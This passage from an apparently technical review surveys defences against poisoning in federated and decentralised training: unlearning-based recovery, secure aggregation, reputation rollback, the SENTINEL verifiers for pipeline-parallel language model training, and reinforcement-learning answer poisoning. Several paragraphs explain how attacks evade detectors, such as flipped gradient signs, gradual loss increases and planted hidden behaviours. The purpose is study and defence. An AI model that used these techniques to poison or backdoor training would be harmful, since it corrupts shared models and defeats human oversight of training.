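Later methods store or rebuild less. The scheme in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) divides training into windows and reconstructs a window when it detects malicious clients in it. Clients send exact updates only at the start of that window, and the server estimates the rest. *FedUP* (2025) prunes the model to remove malicious clients' contributions, but relies on a separate detector to identify those clients.

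Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, start from the poisoned model instead. Their method, FAUN, averages each malicious client's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to find the nearby direction that does most harm. For ten rounds it combines honest training with a step meant to cancel that direction, and then continues with honest training alone. They compared it with FedRecover and two other recovery methods on MNIST, with six of 20 clients malicious:

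| Method | Accuracy after an untargeted attack (%) | Backdoor success after recovery (%) | Accuracy after a backdoor (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744–790 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338–376 |
| Full retraining | 97.8 | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here because it reduces the clients' work by adding to the server's. On CIFAR-10, FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining.

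The speed comparison runs FAUN for 50 rounds and the other methods for 200, but omits the accuracy of retraining after 50 rounds, which would have taken only about 100 seconds. The published update formula also seems to have the wrong sign, which is worth checking before implementing FAUN. Training subtracts malicious gradients from the parameters, so undoing them means adding them back, but the formula subtracts them again. The method also seems unsuited to an attacker who attacks early and then behaves honestly, since the last ten updates would contain no trace of the attack.

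### When the server can't see individual updates

Many federations use secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the server. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a random vector; one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. The server can therefore compute an average but not a median, a trimmed mean or a Krum score. It also can't track each client's influence or store the individual updates that FedRecover needs. The other three measurements still work, because they need only the aggregate and the model.

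Range proofs restore some protection by letting a client prove that a number lies within certain limits without revealing it. If every client proves that its update has norm at most $\tau$, the average is as well protected as with norm clipping. Limits on individual coordinates are weaker, since many small entries can still produce a large norm. Neither kind of proof stops a harmful update of ordinary size.

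The server can also use secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. As with bucketing, one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. Suppose 5% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 1,000 clients per round. With groups of ten, about 40% of groups contain an attacker on average, and in about 3% of rounds at least half of them do, which is enough to defeat a median. Groups of five make that extremely unlikely, but they hide each client's update among only four others.

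Assumpcao and Villas judge whole rounds instead. Clients report the shared model's loss on their own data, and if the average rises by more than 25%, the server restores the last accepted model. It also multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in that round by 0.85, which makes them less likely to be chosen again. After a good round, it multiplies their reputation by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. When one attacker among 12 clients sent noise, the method reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed.

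The published settings have several weaknesses. Since $0.85\times1.2$ is above 1, a client that spoils every other round it joins soon regains its full reputation. Each accepted model also becomes the new reference, so an attacker who raises the loss by 24% a round can increase it more than eightfold in ten rounds without triggering a rollback. Comparing against the lowest loss from a longer period would detect this gradual rise. Clients can also lie about their losses, and the server preferentially selects clients that report high losses for training.

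### Training language models with open groups

Some projects train language models on computers that volunteers or strangers contribute. A large model may not fit on one of these machines, so pipeline parallelism splits it into stages, each a group of layers on a different worker. A worker receives the previous stage's outputs, called activations, and passes its own to the next stage. Gradients with respect to those activations travel in the opposite direction. Robust aggregation can protect the averaging of parameter gradients between copies of a stage, but it doesn't check the messages between stages.

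Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages to check these messages:

1. Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers learn what normal messages look like.
2. Each verifier keeps a running average of the messages at its stage and measures how far each new one is from it, using four distance measures.
3. It flags a message whose distance is far from the recent median compared with the usual spread.
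4. It bans a worker after five flags, or at once for an extreme deviation. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one flag.
5. After a flag, it tells later verifiers not to blame their own workers for errors in the same batch.

The flagging threshold has to be strict. If honest workers triggered independent false alarms in 1% of steps, they would collect five flags after about 900 steps on average.

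The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of accused workers who were malicious, recall is the share of malicious workers that the verifiers caught, and F1 combines the two. The last column gives the validation loss, with the loss from an attack-free run in brackets.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed attacks, 0.6 billion parameters | 83.7 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 3.83 (3.82) |
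| Mixed activation attacks, 4 billion parameters | 94.9 | 68.6 | 79.6 | 3.71 (3.67) |
| Reversed gradients, 0.6 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.89 (3.82) |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped, 0.6 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 (3.82) |

The verifiers also missed every attacker who flipped 10% or 30% of the gradient signs. This is probably because honest gradients vary so much between batches that their running average is close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from that average as the original.

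Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, but the loss rose from 3.82 to 3.99 even though only about one worker in 16 was attacking at any time. That rise means the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. Their convergence theorem is also only first-order, so it doesn't rule out convergence to a saddle point or a poor minimum.

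In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the verifiers caught every worker that sent outdated activations, with a precision of 37.5%. Flagging every worker would have given the same result, because 37.5% of them were malicious.

SENTINEL needs trusted verifiers, honest workers at the first and last stages, and an honest start, so a run that uses it isn't fully open. It was tested against attacks that disrupt training, whereas *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers a participant who controls one middle stage, has no direct access to the text, and tries to plant a hidden behaviour during fine-tuning.

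In reinforcement learning, participants can exchange written answers instead of gradients, which gives attackers a different way to interfere with training. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a method that gives each answer a single score, usually for correctness and format. Training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including unwanted content that the score ignores. When a quarter of participants were malicious, some unwanted behaviours appeared in nearly all of the honest participants' answers within 50 iterations. The main tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters.

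One defence checks whether the shared model could plausibly have written each part of an answer, which works only if all participants hold the same model. It stopped two of the four attacks tested. A second defence uses a separate language model to judge each answer. It accepted under 4% of the poisoned answers in a check on two attacks, but also rejected about a quarter of good ones. It stopped the same two attacks completely. A third attack, which taught false arithmetic, succeeded at first, but the honest models unlearned the error after about 50 iterations. Neither defence stopped correct answers that were needlessly long. Stopping those would require a length limit. The attackers didn't adapt to either defence.

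Blagoev and colleagues mentioned a few test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning, but knew of no active system that paid participants. Payment would give people a reason to cheat even if they had no interest in harming the model. Researchers staged the attacks in all of these studies, so the results show what an attacker could do, not how often anyone has attacked a deployed run.
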